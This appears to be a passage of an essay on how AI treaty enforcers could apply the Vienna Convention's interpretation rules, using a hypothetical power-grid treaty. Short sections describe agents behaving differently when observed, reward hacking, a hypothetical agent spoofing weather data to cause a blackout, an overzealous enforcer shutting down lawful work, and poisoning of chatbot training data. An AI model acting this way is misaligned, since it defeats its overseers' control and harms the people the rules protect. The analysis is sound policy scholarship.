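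The grid treaty would raise the same problem. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that international law contains no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervening in its affairs. The French defence ministry took the opposite view the following year. If Britain and France were the parties, an enforcer asked to read "infiltrate" consistently with the law on sovereignty would first have to decide which government was right. A panel can leave that question open if it can resolve the case another way, but an enforcer might not have that option.

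### "The parties": *EC–Biotech*

The phrase "the parties" can refer to everyone who has joined the treaty being interpreted or only to the states in dispute. The two readings are equivalent for a treaty between two countries, such as the one in *Oil Platforms*, but they differ greatly for the WTO agreements.

The Europeans asked the panel to take account of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which regulates trade in living modified organisms. The panel read "the parties" as all WTO members, so an interpreter had to consider an outside treaty only if it bound every member. None of the three complainants had joined the Protocol, as ASIL notes, so it would also have failed if "the parties" meant only the states in the dispute. Because the panel did not need its broader reading to reach this result, *WTO and MEAs* (2007) describes that reading as a "heavy hint". The panel expressly left open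 what it would do if all the disputing states, but not all WTO members, had accepted the outside rule.

Taken strictly, the all-members reading would exclude nearly every other treaty. Taiwan, for example, belongs to the WTO but cannot join most UN treaties. In a study he completed the same year for the International Law Commission, Martti Koskenniemi warned that this approach would isolate widely accepted treaties, and preferred to ask whether both disputing states were bound by the other treaty. That is more practical, but the same WTO clause could then mean one thing between two members of the Biosafety Protocol and another between two non-members.

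A machine could apply either reading by comparing lists of parties, so this would be the easiest part of Article 31(3)(c) to automate once somebody had chosen a reading. The panel also thought an interpreter could consult a treaty that did not bind all the members as evidence of a word's ordinary meaning, much as one consults a dictionary. An enforcer could then use almost any document, but would have to give it less authority than a binding rule.

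### The climate opinions

International courts have recently been more willing than the *EC–Biotech* panel to read treaties together. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, which states must take all necessary measures to control. It also held that states should judge which measures are necessary partly by the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement. Yemen had joined the law of the sea convention but had not ratified the Paris Agreement, so under the strict reading in *EC–Biotech* the tribunal would have needed another basis for considering that goal.

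The International Court of Justice went further in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, its unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties were a special regime that displaced the general law on environmental harm. One rule displaces another on the same subject only if the two are actually inconsistent or states meant one to exclude the other. The Court held that the climate treaties, human rights law and the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm inform one another. In its view, a state that fully complies with the climate treaties has probably largely met its customary duties, but treaty compliance does not guarantee this.

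This guidance is sensible for a government lawyer, but it makes an AI enforcer's task longer. Under the argument the Court rejected, the enforcer could have read only the climate treaties. If every body of law informs the others, an interpreter can begin with any of them, and the Court did not say when the adjustment is complete.

### Where the search stops

Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that systemic integration could overwhelm an agent. To clear a single action, it might have to search an enormous body of treaties and judgments and write very long reasoning traces (the intermediate reasoning a language model produces before its answer). Some of the rules it found would conflict. A few priority rules exist, such as the rule that obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties, but most treaties have equal rank.

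The first of their three replies is to limit how thorough the agent has to be, so that compliance stays feasible. This makes sense for a treaty-following agent arranging fuel deliveries, but it is more troubling for an enforcer, which might penalise a state because it reached its search limit before finding the rule that permitted the conduct.

Maas and Olasunkanmi's second reply is to draft the treaty more fully, filling gaps in advance and stating how it interacts with other agreements. They add that AI systems could help drafters find likely conflicts. Fuller drafting deals with the problem at its source, but drafters can't address rules that do not yet exist. Maas and Olasunkanmi also warn that longer texts may introduce new ambiguities.

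The third reply is to search one regime at a time and stop at the first body of law that offers guidance. Suppose the two states in the grid dispute have also joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires its members to criminalise unauthorised "access" to computer systems. Its explanatory report describes access as entering a system and excludes merely sending it a message. An agent that began there could conclude that mapping a network from outside is not infiltration, and stop. Suppose the same states also have an older agreement that forbids "any action aimed at" damaging each other's power stations. If the agent began with that agreement instead, it could stop after concluding that the mapping was preparation for an attack and therefore infiltration.

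The answer therefore depends on the search order whenever two bodies of law give conflicting guidance. If the order is random, agents can often disagree. For example, if three bodies of law would permit the mapping and one would prohibit it, each agent has a three-in-four chance of finding a favourable one first. Two agents searching independently would then reach opposite answers three times in eight. Choosing the order by reasoning would remove the randomness, but a government that controlled its agent's instructions could steer the agent towards a convenient starting point.

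The parties could make the answers consistent by fixing the search order in the treaty, but they would then be adopting a ranking of legal regimes that Article 31(3)(c) does not contain. Stopping at the first relevant rule is also hard to reconcile with the clause, which requires interpreters to take account of "any" relevant rules. A more faithful method would search all of an agreed list and report a branch point if the results conflict.

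Courts seldom have to find all the relevant rules themselves, because the opposing sides do much of the searching. The Europeans brought the Biosafety Protocol to the panel's attention, and the complainants explained why it should not count. A shared enforcer could likewise give each government a fixed period to name the rules it relies on, but not when the enforcer has only seconds to decide whether to cut off an agent's computing power.

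## Good faith, object and purpose

The case against the agent in the power-grid dispute rests on the treaty's preamble, in which the two governments resolved to stop attacks before they start. This is an argument from the treaty's object and purpose. The Convention does not define that phrase, or the "good faith" that Article 31(1) also requires, so whoever builds a machine interpreter would have to decide how it should apply each one.

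### Finding the purpose

Villiger (2009), in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, treats "object" and "purpose" as one idea that covers a treaty's aims, its nature and its end. He accepts that a treaty may have many purposes, and thinks one of them will certainly be to maintain the balance of rights and obligations the treaty creates. That purpose often conflicts with the others, because a reading that advances a treaty's main aim may also give one party new duties.

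Article 31 does not specify where to look for a treaty's purpose. Interpreters traditionally start with the preamble or a general clause near the beginning, but Villiger thinks that everything Articles 31 and 32 allow them to consult can help. The inquiry is circular, because interpreters read the words in the light of the purpose and infer the purpose largely from the words. Lawyers go back and forth between the words and the purpose until the two seem to fit. A machine could do the same, but two machines that started with different guesses about the purpose might reach different readings, each of them consistent.

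Even a purpose that everyone accepts can be stated narrowly or broadly, and the interpreter's choice of wording largely decides the case. The purpose of the power-grid treaty could accurately be described as keeping foreign agents out of grid networks, preventing blackouts, or preventing a war that a blackout could start. If the purpose is to keep agents out, mapping a network from outside is harmless. If it is to prevent blackouts, the mapping matters when it is a step towards causing one. If it is to prevent war, the answer may depend on how alarmed the other government would be to discover the mapping.

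Negotiators also limit how far a treaty pursues its purpose. The preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention says the parties are determined "to exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". Yet the treaty bans tear gas only as a method of warfare and lets police use it against rioters. A machine that reasoned from the preamble alone could conclude that the police were in breach. The exception is part of what the parties agreed, and some governments might not have joined without it.

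Some treaties have openly competing aims. The 1946 whaling convention, at issue in the *Whaling* case of 2014, was meant both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. An interpreter can accurately cite either aim, and Article 31 does not rank them.

### Choosing a meaning or overriding it

In Villiger's view, the text limits how interpreters can use a treaty's purpose. Purpose can help them choose among a word's ordinary meanings, but if they adopt a meaning outside that range, they are revising the treaty. In the grid dispute, an interpreter could use purpose to help choose between the engineer's narrow sense of "infiltrate" and the intelligence officer's broad one. The interpreter could not use it to make the word cover bombing a power station, even though bombing would defeat the treaty's aims far more thoroughly than mapping.

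The drafters of the Vienna rules could have followed a 1935 proposal by a group of Harvard scholars, who wanted interpreters to read a treaty in the light of its "general purpose" and treat the text as one source of evidence among several. Miles (2025), in *Implied Terms In Treaties*, traces how the International Law Commission moved away from this approach and made the text the main object of interpretation, while keeping purpose as an aid. He fears that interpreters would otherwise fill gaps in a treaty with their own ideas of its purpose.

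Not every court has accepted that limit. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* singles out the European Court of Justice, which in a 1961 case about Dutch coal mines rejected the ordinary meaning of terms in favour of a "Community meaning" that it constructed itself. The Court used the Vienna rules more readily for agreements with outside countries than for the Community's own treaties. It could depart from ordinary meaning because the member states had set up a permanent court and kept accepting its judgments. Two rival governments sharing an AI enforcer would probably be less willing to accept such departures.

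A tribunal that has overridden a treaty's words can also nearly always say that it only chose among their meanings. According to the same commentary, Article 31 leaves interpreters enough latitude to reach a purpose-driven result by several routes.

### Two tribunals and one kind of treaty

Investment treaties show how much interpretation depends on the choice of purpose. In these treaties, states promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually bring claims against the host government before an arbitral tribunal. The treaties have similar aims and often similar wording.

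SGS, a Swiss company, inspected goods bound for the Philippines and claimed that the Philippine government had not paid what it owed. The treaty between Switzerland and the Philippines required each state to "observe any obligation it has assumed with regard to specific investments". The Philippines argued that the clause covered obligations under other international agreements, not debts under a contract.

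In its 2004 decision in *SGS Société Générale de Surveillance v. Republic of the Philippines*, the ICSID tribunal first considered the treaty's wording and found that "any obligation" could include a contractual one. It then considered the treaty's purpose, which was to promote and protect investments, and the aim stated in its preamble of creating and maintaining "favourable conditions" for them. The tribunal inferred that it was legitimate to resolve uncertainties "so as to favour the protection of covered investments". On this reading, a government that failed to honour its contract with an investor also breached the treaty.

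*Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006) concerned a Dutch company that held shares in a large Czech bank. The Czech government helped other large banks with their bad loans but not this one, which it placed under forced administration in 2000. The treaty between the Netherlands and the Czech Republic promised investors "fair and equitable treatment", and its preamble expressed a desire to extend and intensify the two countries' economic relations. The tribunal inferred from the preamble that protecting investors was a necessary element of the treaty alongside this wider aim, not its only aim. It reasoned that if tribunals exaggerated the protection, governments might become reluctant to admit foreign investment, which would defeat the wider aim. It therefore called for a balanced approach.

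Both tribunals could agree that protecting investors encourages investment, but they disagree about whether more protection always serves the treaty. The *SGS* tribunal treated protection as the goal, so it could resolve any doubt in the investor's favor. The *Saluka* tribunal treated it as a means of encouraging investment and predicted that governments would respond to excessive protection by refusing foreign investment. That prediction is plausible, but the tribunal cited no evidence for it, and nobody could confirm it by reading the treaty. Economists still disagree about how much investment these treaties attract.

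The difference in wording between the preambles explains less than it seems to about why the two tribunals started from different premises. The *SGS* tribunal quoted the second paragraph of the Swiss treaty's preamble. Swiss investment treaties of the period usually open with a wish to intensify economic cooperation for the benefit of both states, which is close to what the *Saluka* tribunal called the overall aim. Either tribunal could probably have reached the other's premise by emphasising a different line of its own treaty's preamble.

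The tribunals were interpreting different promises, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of their attitudes. Those attitudes also did not determine who won. The *Saluka* tribunal still found that the Czech Republic had treated the investor unfairly. SGS won its argument about the meaning of the clause, but IISD's *SGS v. Philippines* (2018) notes that the tribunal stayed the case because the contract sent disputes to the Philippine courts.

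A closer comparison is SGS's claim against Pakistan, which another tribunal had considered in 2003. The company provided similar services there, under a treaty with a similar though vaguer clause. That tribunal worried that SGS's reading was "susceptible of almost indefinite expansion" and preferred to resolve doubt in the way that burdened the state less. The later tribunal found the earlier tribunal's reasons unconvincing. An AI enforcer would need to be told which party should benefit from doubt, and experienced arbitrators have given opposite answers.

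### The principle of effectiveness

The tribunal in the Philippine case also complained that the Pakistan decision had failed to give the clause any clear meaning. It was appealing to the principle of effectiveness, which Villiger derives from good faith together with object and purpose. He quotes the International Law Commission's statement that if one of two readings enables a treaty to have "appropriate effects" and the other does not, interpreters should adopt the first.

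The Commission considered giving effectiveness its own article. According to Miles, it dropped the idea partly because good faith already implied the principle, and partly because members feared a separate article would encourage expansive readings. They wanted a rule that kept provisions from being redundant without maximising their effect. Miles accepts that when two readings are equally open, effectiveness can also favour the one that better realises what the drafters intended, but he thinks the case for adding an unwritten term must be very strong.

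The International Court of Justice met that standard in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide but does not expressly forbid them to commit it. The Court held that the duty to prevent genocide necessarily implied a duty not to commit it. Otherwise a state would have to restrain people over whom it had some influence, but would remain free under the Convention to commit genocide with its own army.

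Ukraine later tried to extend this argument. It claimed that Russia had abused the Convention by using false allegations of genocide to justify its 2022 invasion, and relied on the Court's earlier remark that states must prevent genocide within the limits of international law. In 2024 the Court replied that those limits came from other rules, which the Convention had not incorporated. The Convention's central duty would not make sense without a prohibition on committing genocide, but the Convention could operate without a ban on unlawful invasions.

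An interpreter cannot always use the principle of effectiveness to save a procedure that one side has blocked. The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent certain disputes to commissions of three. Each side was to name one member, and the UN Secretary-General could appoint the third if the two sides failed to agree on one. The three governments refused to name their members. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the Secretary-General could not then fill the third seat, even though the governments had a duty to make their appointments. The Court said its task was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". By the same reasoning, if a state disconnected its agents from a shared enforcer and the treaty provided no remedy, the enforcer could not invent one.

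The principle of effectiveness may also show that a treaty lacks a term without showing what the term should be. The Algiers Accords required the United States to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts but set no deadline. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal inferred that the United States had to do so within a reasonable time. Miles recounts that the tribunal then had to look elsewhere for a specific deadline, and based it on the six to nine months that a companion declaration gave for settling claims. A machine could have found that period quickly, but it would still have needed a reason to apply a timetable for negotiation to the ending of lawsuits.

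In its narrow form, the principle of effectiveness gives little support to the government that objects to the mapping of its grid. If "infiltrate" covers only getting inside, the clause still prohibits break-ins, so it isn't redundant. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi give effectiveness a larger role by describing advancing the treaty's aims as an overarching goal of interpretation. A machine that took this literally would almost always prefer the broader reading, which is the result the Commission wanted to avoid.

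### Can a machine act in good faith?

In ordinary speech, good faith means honest intentions. If a machine has no intentions, or none that anyone can verify, it seems unable to satisfy the first requirement of Article 31. The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, but this does not answer the objection, because an eligible interpreter may still be unable to follow the rule.

A better answer is that good faith can be a standard for conduct. Villiger cites a 1990 British government memorandum, written for an arbitration with the United States over Heathrow Airport charges, which described good faith as "a standard against which" conduct "can be measured". In his own account, which fits this description fairly well, good faith requires parties to act honestly, fairly and reasonably, to take no unfair advantage, and to respect expectations they have legitimately raised in others.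 It also rules out overly literal readings.

Engineers could test for much of this, and more directly than human judges are usually tested for impartiality. They could give an enforcer the logs from the power-grid case twice, swapping the two countries' names the second time. An enforcer that found infiltration only when one country did the mapping would fail the standard, regardless of its internal workings. Engineers could also check whether it kept the same meaning of "infiltrate" in a later case where that meaning hurt the other country.

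The conduct standard does not consider why a party adopts a reading. One government may adopt the narrow meaning of "infiltrate" because its lawyers believe it is correct, and another because it is planning an attack. Their legal submissions could be identical, but only the first government is being honest. Over time a dishonest reader may reveal itself through inconsistency, but this is less reassuring when the reader is a capable machine. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that an agent might appear to follow a treaty only while it is being observed, and that an agent skilled enough at legal reasoning could produce rationalisations whose flaws nobody would detect.

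The British memorandum also described the conduct of a "subject of the law", someone with legal duties. Maas and Olasunkanmi deliberately avoid giving their agents that status. The agents follow a treaty only in a "thin, functional sense", by checking their plans against its text, and the duties remain with the state. If a government's agent reads the treaty dishonestly, the other party can complain to that government. A shared enforcer would not act for any single government, so the treaty would have to specify who answers for its conduct.

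Good faith may matter less for a neutral interpreter than it seems to. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* calls it a largely "meta-legal" notion that applies above all to the parties, and regards effectiveness as a matter of the judge's method. The parties are the ones who could gain from a dishonest reading. They mainly need a shared enforcer to be consistent and impartial and to avoid absurdly literal readings, and they can look for all of these qualities in its behaviour.

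### Loopholes and over-reach

Engineers face a similar difficulty with purpose. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to race but rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

Maas and Olasunkanmi fear that treaties could have a similar problem, which they call "governance misspecification". If a treaty sets out constraints without explaining what they are for, an agent may find ways around them. The comparison with the boat is imperfect, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about why states make treaties and may infer the purpose without being told. But an agent that infers the purpose may still ignore it if its instructions are to obey the text and otherwise serve its government.

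Suppose such an agent has orders to black out a region across the border. The treaty forbids infiltrating the grid's network, so the agent sends false readings to a public weather service that the grid's operators rely on. The operators expect a violent storm and shut down the lines themselves. Without entering the network, the agent has caused the disaster the treaty was supposed to prevent.

Telling the enforcer to advance the treaty's purpose creates the opposite danger. An enforcer told to prevent attacks could reason that an attack on a power grid begins with learning how the grid works. It might then cut off an agent that was translating the other country's electrical engineering textbooks. Neither government agreed to a ban on studying textbooks, so the enforcer would have created a new obligation and punished someone for breaching it.

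A government's own treaty-following agent and a shared enforcer would probably err in different directions. The government has a reason to favour a literal reading, because it benefits when its agent finds a loophole and is worse off when the agent refuses lawful work. The designers of a shared enforcer might favour a broader reading, since a blackout it failed to prevent would attract more attention than a few unnecessary shutdowns.

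Using a treaty's purpose only to choose among meanings would restrain an over-zealous enforcer. The enforcer would first list the meanings the words can bear, then choose the one that best fits the purpose. Nobody uses "infiltrate" for reading a textbook, so the enforcer would not act against the translating agent. Mapping from outside would remain a hard case.

This order of work would not close the weather loophole, because sending false readings to a weather service isn't infiltrating a grid in any normal sense of the word. Good faith would not close it either. Villiger says that good faith prevents a party from evading its obligations, but that it has no normative quality of its own. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, holding that good faith does not create obligations where none would otherwise exist. The injured government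 might have a claim under another rule of international law, but an enforcer with authority over this treaty alone would have to report the gap and leave the parties to amend the text.

### Stating the purpose more fully

Maas and Olasunkanmi advise drafters to set out a treaty's aims clearly and exhaustively, in the preamble or the articles. This is sound advice when those aims don't conflict. If the grid treaty's stated aim were to prevent any AI agent from causing a blackout, an interpreter would have less room to describe its purpose as keeping intruders out of networks.

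Interpreting a treaty by its purpose works less well when the parties have conflicting aims. In the preamble to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the parties state that they want to prevent the wider spread of nuclear weapons and to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. It does not specify whether the right includes enriching uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Iran has long maintained that it does, American officials have often denied it, and each side can cite a purpose clearly stated in the preamble.

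A machine instructed to advance non-proliferation would tend to restrict enrichment, and one instructed to advance peaceful use would tend to permit it. A machine given both instructions would also need information on how much risk of a bomb the parties were willing to accept for the sake of nuclear power. A longer preamble would help only if it included that information.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that treaties could contain explicit hierarchies of norms and obligations. This is more promising, because an interpreter could use the ranking to decide between conflicting aims, but it is also harder to negotiate. Governments often leave their aims unranked because each hopes that its own will prevail later, and Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that states can sometimes agree only on superficial ideas.

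The two governments in the grid dispute might well have wanted both to prevent blackouts and to keep their freedom to gather intelligence. A preamble that stated both aims would have explained why they disagree about mapping, but it would not have settled who is right. A short definition of "infiltrate" that expressly included or excluded reconnaissance would have settled it.

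## Later agreements and practice of the parties

Two governments that left "infiltrate" undefined in the power-grid treaty can still settle its meaning after they sign, either by agreeing on a definition or by acting for years in a way that shows they share one. Article 31(3) requires interpreters to take account of both. An AI enforcer seems well suited to this work because it could read more diplomatic correspondence in an afternoon than a foreign ministry's lawyers could in a year, but it would still have to decide what the correspondence proves.

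The fullest guidance on this part of the Vienna rules is a set of thirteen conclusions that the International Law Commission (2018) adopted with a long commentary. The UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which brought them to the attention of "all who may be called upon to interpret treaties". The conclusions are not binding by themselves.

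### Agreement, shared practice and one-sided practice

A later agreement under Article 31(3)(a) is a deliberate joint act by all the parties, such as an exchange of letters. It needs no particular form and need not be legally binding, but the parties must intend it to clarify the treaty or how it applies. In a 1999 case before Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal, one side presented an immigration booklet that stated it reflected the "common view of the British and Chinese sides" of a joint liaison group. The court declined to treat the booklet as an agreement on the Sino-British Joint Declaration because it did not think the booklet's purpose was to interpret or apply that treaty.

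Under Article 31(3)(b), an interpreter infers the parties' agreement from separate acts. A tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement did this in 2008, in a case Canadian cattle producers brought against the United States. The American government argued that various actions by the three member states together amounted to an agreement on what the treaty meant. The tribunal found too little evidence of an agreement under Article 31(3)(a), but held that the same evidence showed a practice establishing the parties' agreement under Article 31(3)(b).

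Practice by only some of the parties is a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, which an interpreter may consult or ignore. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island*, one side had commissioned a technical expert's report on the river and kept it internal. The report could not establish an agreement with the other government, which had never seen it, but the International Court of Justice said the report could support conclusions the judges had reached by other means.

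Even a clear agreement among all the parties doesn't automatically settle a treaty's meaning, since Article 31(3) only requires interpreters to take it into account. In *Treaty Interpretation*, Gardiner (2015) cites the international lawyer James Crawford, who asked why an agreement among the states that own a treaty should not simply decide what it means. Crawford answered that such agreements range from formal texts to press releases, and may themselves be hard to interpret. Gardiner finds it difficult to name a case in which other considerations outweighed a clear agreement. A machine could therefore treat a signed, specific agreement between the two governments as settling what "infiltrate" means, and would very rarely be wrong.

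Practice can also lead to an interpretation that departs from a treaty's wording. The text of Article 5 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation seems to let charter flights land en route without prior permission. But states have long required permission, and according to the International Law Commission they now generally accept that the article means this. A machine that had only the text would allow the pilot to land without permission. The Commission presumes that parties are interpreting their treaty when they act in this way, and says that states have not generally recognised a power to amend treaties through practice. It does not say how far an interpretation can depart from the text before it becomes an amendment.

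### Why the parties acted as they did

The Commission identifies practice mainly by asking whether the parties have taken a position on what the treaty means. States often do the same thing for different reasons, and only some of those reasons involve the treaty. In 1962 Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice considered whether UN members had accepted certain spending by continuing to pay their contributions. He doubted that anyone could infer a legal obligation from payment alone, and warned that an argument from practice "if taken too far, can be question-begging".

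In 1988, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal divided over what a party's later conduct showed about a treaty. The Algiers Accords did not expressly require the United States to compensate Iran for military equipment that it refused to export, but in 1981 the American government had written to Iran that it would reimburse the cost as far as possible. The majority cited this letter as support for an implied duty to compensate under the Accords. Judge Howard Holtzmann objected that the same letter was equally consistent with a duty under the original sales contracts, and that nothing showed the United States had written it because of the treaty.

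Some of the Commission's own examples are hard to reconcile with its test. One is the protocol under which medical vehicles in civil wars "shall" display the red cross or an equivalent emblem. In Afghanistan, Germany and several allies covered the emblem because attackers were targeting vehicles that carried it. The Commission thinks this may confirm that states have some discretion over when to display it. But the governments were clearly trying to protect their medics, and may have given little thought to what "shall" meant. The Commission says elsewhere that an agreement to stop applying a treaty temporarily is not an interpretation of it, and these governments may have been doing something similar.

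Suppose each government in the grid dispute has mapped the other's network for three years, and neither has complained. Both may believe the treaty allows mapping. Each may believe mapping is a breach but prefer not to raise it while doing the same. Or they may have a tacit truce that will last as long as relations stay good. The network logs would look identical in all three cases, but only in the first would the practice reflect agreement on the treaty's meaning.

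The rule is also circular. The Commission says that a "manifest misapplication" of a treaty does not count as applying it, because application requires good faith, though an honest mistake does count. An interpreter therefore needs some idea of what the treaty means before deciding which conduct can be used as evidence of its meaning. Human judges handle this by excluding only flagrant cases, and a machine could do the same if someone specified what counts as flagrant.

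### Resolutions without Japan

*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows the part of the test that a machine could apply most easily. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan licensed a large programme in the Southern Ocean. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand intervened. Australia and New Zealand relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's decision-making body, that discouraged lethal research.

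The Court said they had overstated the importance of these resolutions. Many had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not count as a later agreement on the treaty's meaning or as practice that established one. The Court gave more weight to resolutions that the members had adopted by consensus, which asked governments to consider whether they could achieve their research aims without killing whales. But it found that these resolutions did not require a government to use lethal methods only when no others were available.

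Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four. The judges found that the programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, partly because they saw little sign that Japan had studied non-lethal methods. An enforcer that correctly rejected the resolutions under the law on later practice, but stopped there, might have decided the case wrongly.

An AI enforcer can look up whether Japan voted for a resolution, but consensus is harder to interpret because it means only that nobody formally objected. Under the conclusions annexed by the UN General Assembly, the test for a decision by a meeting of a treaty's parties is whether it expresses "agreement in substance" on interpretation, whatever procedure the meeting used. Delegates sometimes let a text through because they are tired or think it commits them to nothing, and the minutes may not record this.

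### How much practice is enough

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body set a demanding standard for subsequent practice in *Japan–Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), a dispute over Japan taxing shochu, a local spirit, less than imported drinks such as vodka. The panel had counted earlier panel reports that the member states had formally adopted as subsequent practice. The Appellate Body disagreed. It defined subsequent practice as a "concordant, common and consistent" sequence of acts or pronouncements that forms a pattern implying the parties' agreement, and said an isolated act is generally not enough.

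The International Law Commission declined to adopt "concordant, common and consistent" as a minimum standard for practice. It traced the phrase to an earlier book by Ian Sinclair, which said more loosely that the *value* of practice depends on how far it has these three qualities. The Commission prefers Sinclair's version. It thinks that even a single act must be taken into account if it really establishes the parties' agreement, although one act seldom does. It seems a programmer could measure each quality and set a threshold for it, but thresholds could exclude practice that the Commission would take into account.

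The number of parties that follow a practice does little to settle whether they agree on a treaty's meaning. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights treated near-unanimous state practice as agreement, calling it "uniform and consistent" while recognising that two states, Cyprus and the United Kingdom, might be exceptions. A WTO panel later considered a claim that seventy-six members calculated anti-dumping duties differently from the United States. It would not treat the practice of a large majority as agreement while other members disputed the point, and replied that the claim would show only that a considerable number of members had taken another approach. The Commission accepts that different interpreters may evaluate such evidence differently. A programmer would have to choose a threshold, and could cite respectable authority for more than one.

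The weight of relevant practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeated it. The Commission thinks that more than "technical or unmindful repetition" may be needed to add weight. Specific evidence can outweigh a larger general pattern. In *Plama v. Bulgaria*, the investor pointed to the generous arbitration clauses in treaties that Bulgaria had signed with other countries during the 1990s. The tribunal gave more weight to a single failed negotiation in 1998, when Bulgaria and Cyprus had discussed revising the arbitration clause in their own treaty. It reasoned that they would hardly have discussed a revision if they thought the treaty already gave investors the wider rights.

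### When silence counts

A practice can establish agreement even if some parties don't act. Under the 2018 conclusions, silence can amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The International Court of Justice applied a strict test in *Kasikili/Sedudu Island*, where Namibia relied on the long use of the island by the Masubia, a local people. The Court said this use could count as such practice only if the authorities on Namibia's side had linked it to a belief about the boundary, and if those on the other side were "fully aware of and accepted" it as confirming the boundary.

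Judge Leonid Skotnikov relied on silence more readily in *Navigational and Related Rights*, the case about "comercio" on the San Juan River. He rejected the majority's argument that the word's meaning was bound to change, but reached the same result because Costa Rica had run tourist boats on the river for at least a decade and Nicaragua had allowed them without protest. A machine could confirm that Nicaragua never protested, but it would have more trouble confirming that Nicaragua ought to have done so, since a government may tolerate a neighbour's tourist boats out of courtesy.

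Under the conclusions' one firm rule on silence, interpreters must not presume that a government's silence means it accepts an interpretation announced by a committee of independent experts set up under a treaty. A programmer could use this default directly. For silence between governments, the conclusions provide only the phrase about circumstances. The British silence over the Dutch map and the Thai silence over the French one show how much can depend on that phrase.

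### What is data and what is judgment

To apply Article 31(3)(b), a machine would need a complete, dated record of what the parties did, a way to attribute each act to a state, and a rule for interpreting silence, all of which depend partly on data.

| Requirement | What a machine could look up | What somebody would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A complete record | Votes, published statements, laws and court judgments | Whether the unpublished material could change the answer |
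| Attribution | Who acted, and for which body | Whether a junior official or contractor represented the government's position |
| Dates | When each act took place and when the parties fixed the treaty's text | Whether acts during a negotiation or a dispute deserve less weight |
| A rule for silence | Whether a government received notice, and whether it replied | Whether the circumstances called for a reply |

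The record will have gaps, because governments can make an interpretive agreement without publishing or registering it. The gaps are likely to be worst in the field the grid treaty covers, because states rarely announce what their agents do in foreign networks. Secret mapping cannot show a shared understanding with a government that does not know about it, so an enforcer with privileged access to both sides' logs should not treat everything in them as practice.

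Attribution depends more on an official's function than on rank. The Commission thinks that the practice of local or junior officials can count if it is sufficiently unequivocal and the government could be expected to know of it and did not contradict it within a reasonable time. For some time, French tax officials did not collect tax on the pensions of retired UNESCO staff living in France. In 2003 an arbitral tribunal accepted that this could in principle be relevant practice, but gave decisive weight to contrary statements by the French government. In another case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal attributed the conduct of Iran's central bank to Iran, but refused to attribute the conduct of private American banks to the United States. A machine could apply that distinction from a list of public bodies, but a private security company that scans foreign networks under a government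 contract would be harder to classify.

Of the four requirements, the date is the easiest to check mechanically, but it still takes judgment. Practice can begin as soon as the parties have fixed the text, even if the treaty is not yet in force. But the tribunal in the *Beagle Channel* arbitration between Argentina and Chile thought that acts during settlement talks might temporarily lose their value as evidence. In *Peru v. Chile* (2014), the International Court of Justice preferred practice close to the date when the agreement entered into force. Neither decision gives a formula for reducing an act's weight based on when it occurred.

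### Flooding the record

A human lawyer usually starts from official documents, but a language model has learned from the internet, which contains far more commentary on what states do than official statements by the states themselves. International lawyers who have tried chatbots on questions of customary law warn that a model may be swayed by how often a claim is made, regardless of who makes it. They also foresee governments placing material online so that models will absorb it. Giving weight to repetition would be a serious error under Article 31(3)(b), because two short diplomatic notes might settle whether the parties agree on the meaning of "infiltrate", even if a thousand blog posts had claimed otherwise.

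The best-known real attempt at something similar is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes several million pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, and some researchers suspect they are meant for the software that collects text for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. When Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year, only about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. About 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mostly in response to questions on which there was little reliable material.

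The two results conflict less than they seem to, because NewsGuard built its questions around falsehoods that the network was known to spread, and worded some of them as a leading or malicious user might. Both tests are too old to show how often the models of late 2026 would fail. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is more useful than either percentage, because it suggests that planted material works best where there is little else to find. There would be little else to find on the meaning of one clause in a two-party treaty, since newspapers would seldom discuss it and most of the official correspondence would be private. A few dozen plausible legal commentaries, rather than millions of articles, might be enough for a government to dominate the search results.

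One defence is an authenticated register, where the parties would deposit their official statements, laws and protests under a digital signature. The enforcer would accept evidence of practice only from this register. This would guard well against forgeries and outsiders, since an article on an unknown website could not be used as evidence. The register would also provide reliable dates and show when each government received notice of the other's position.

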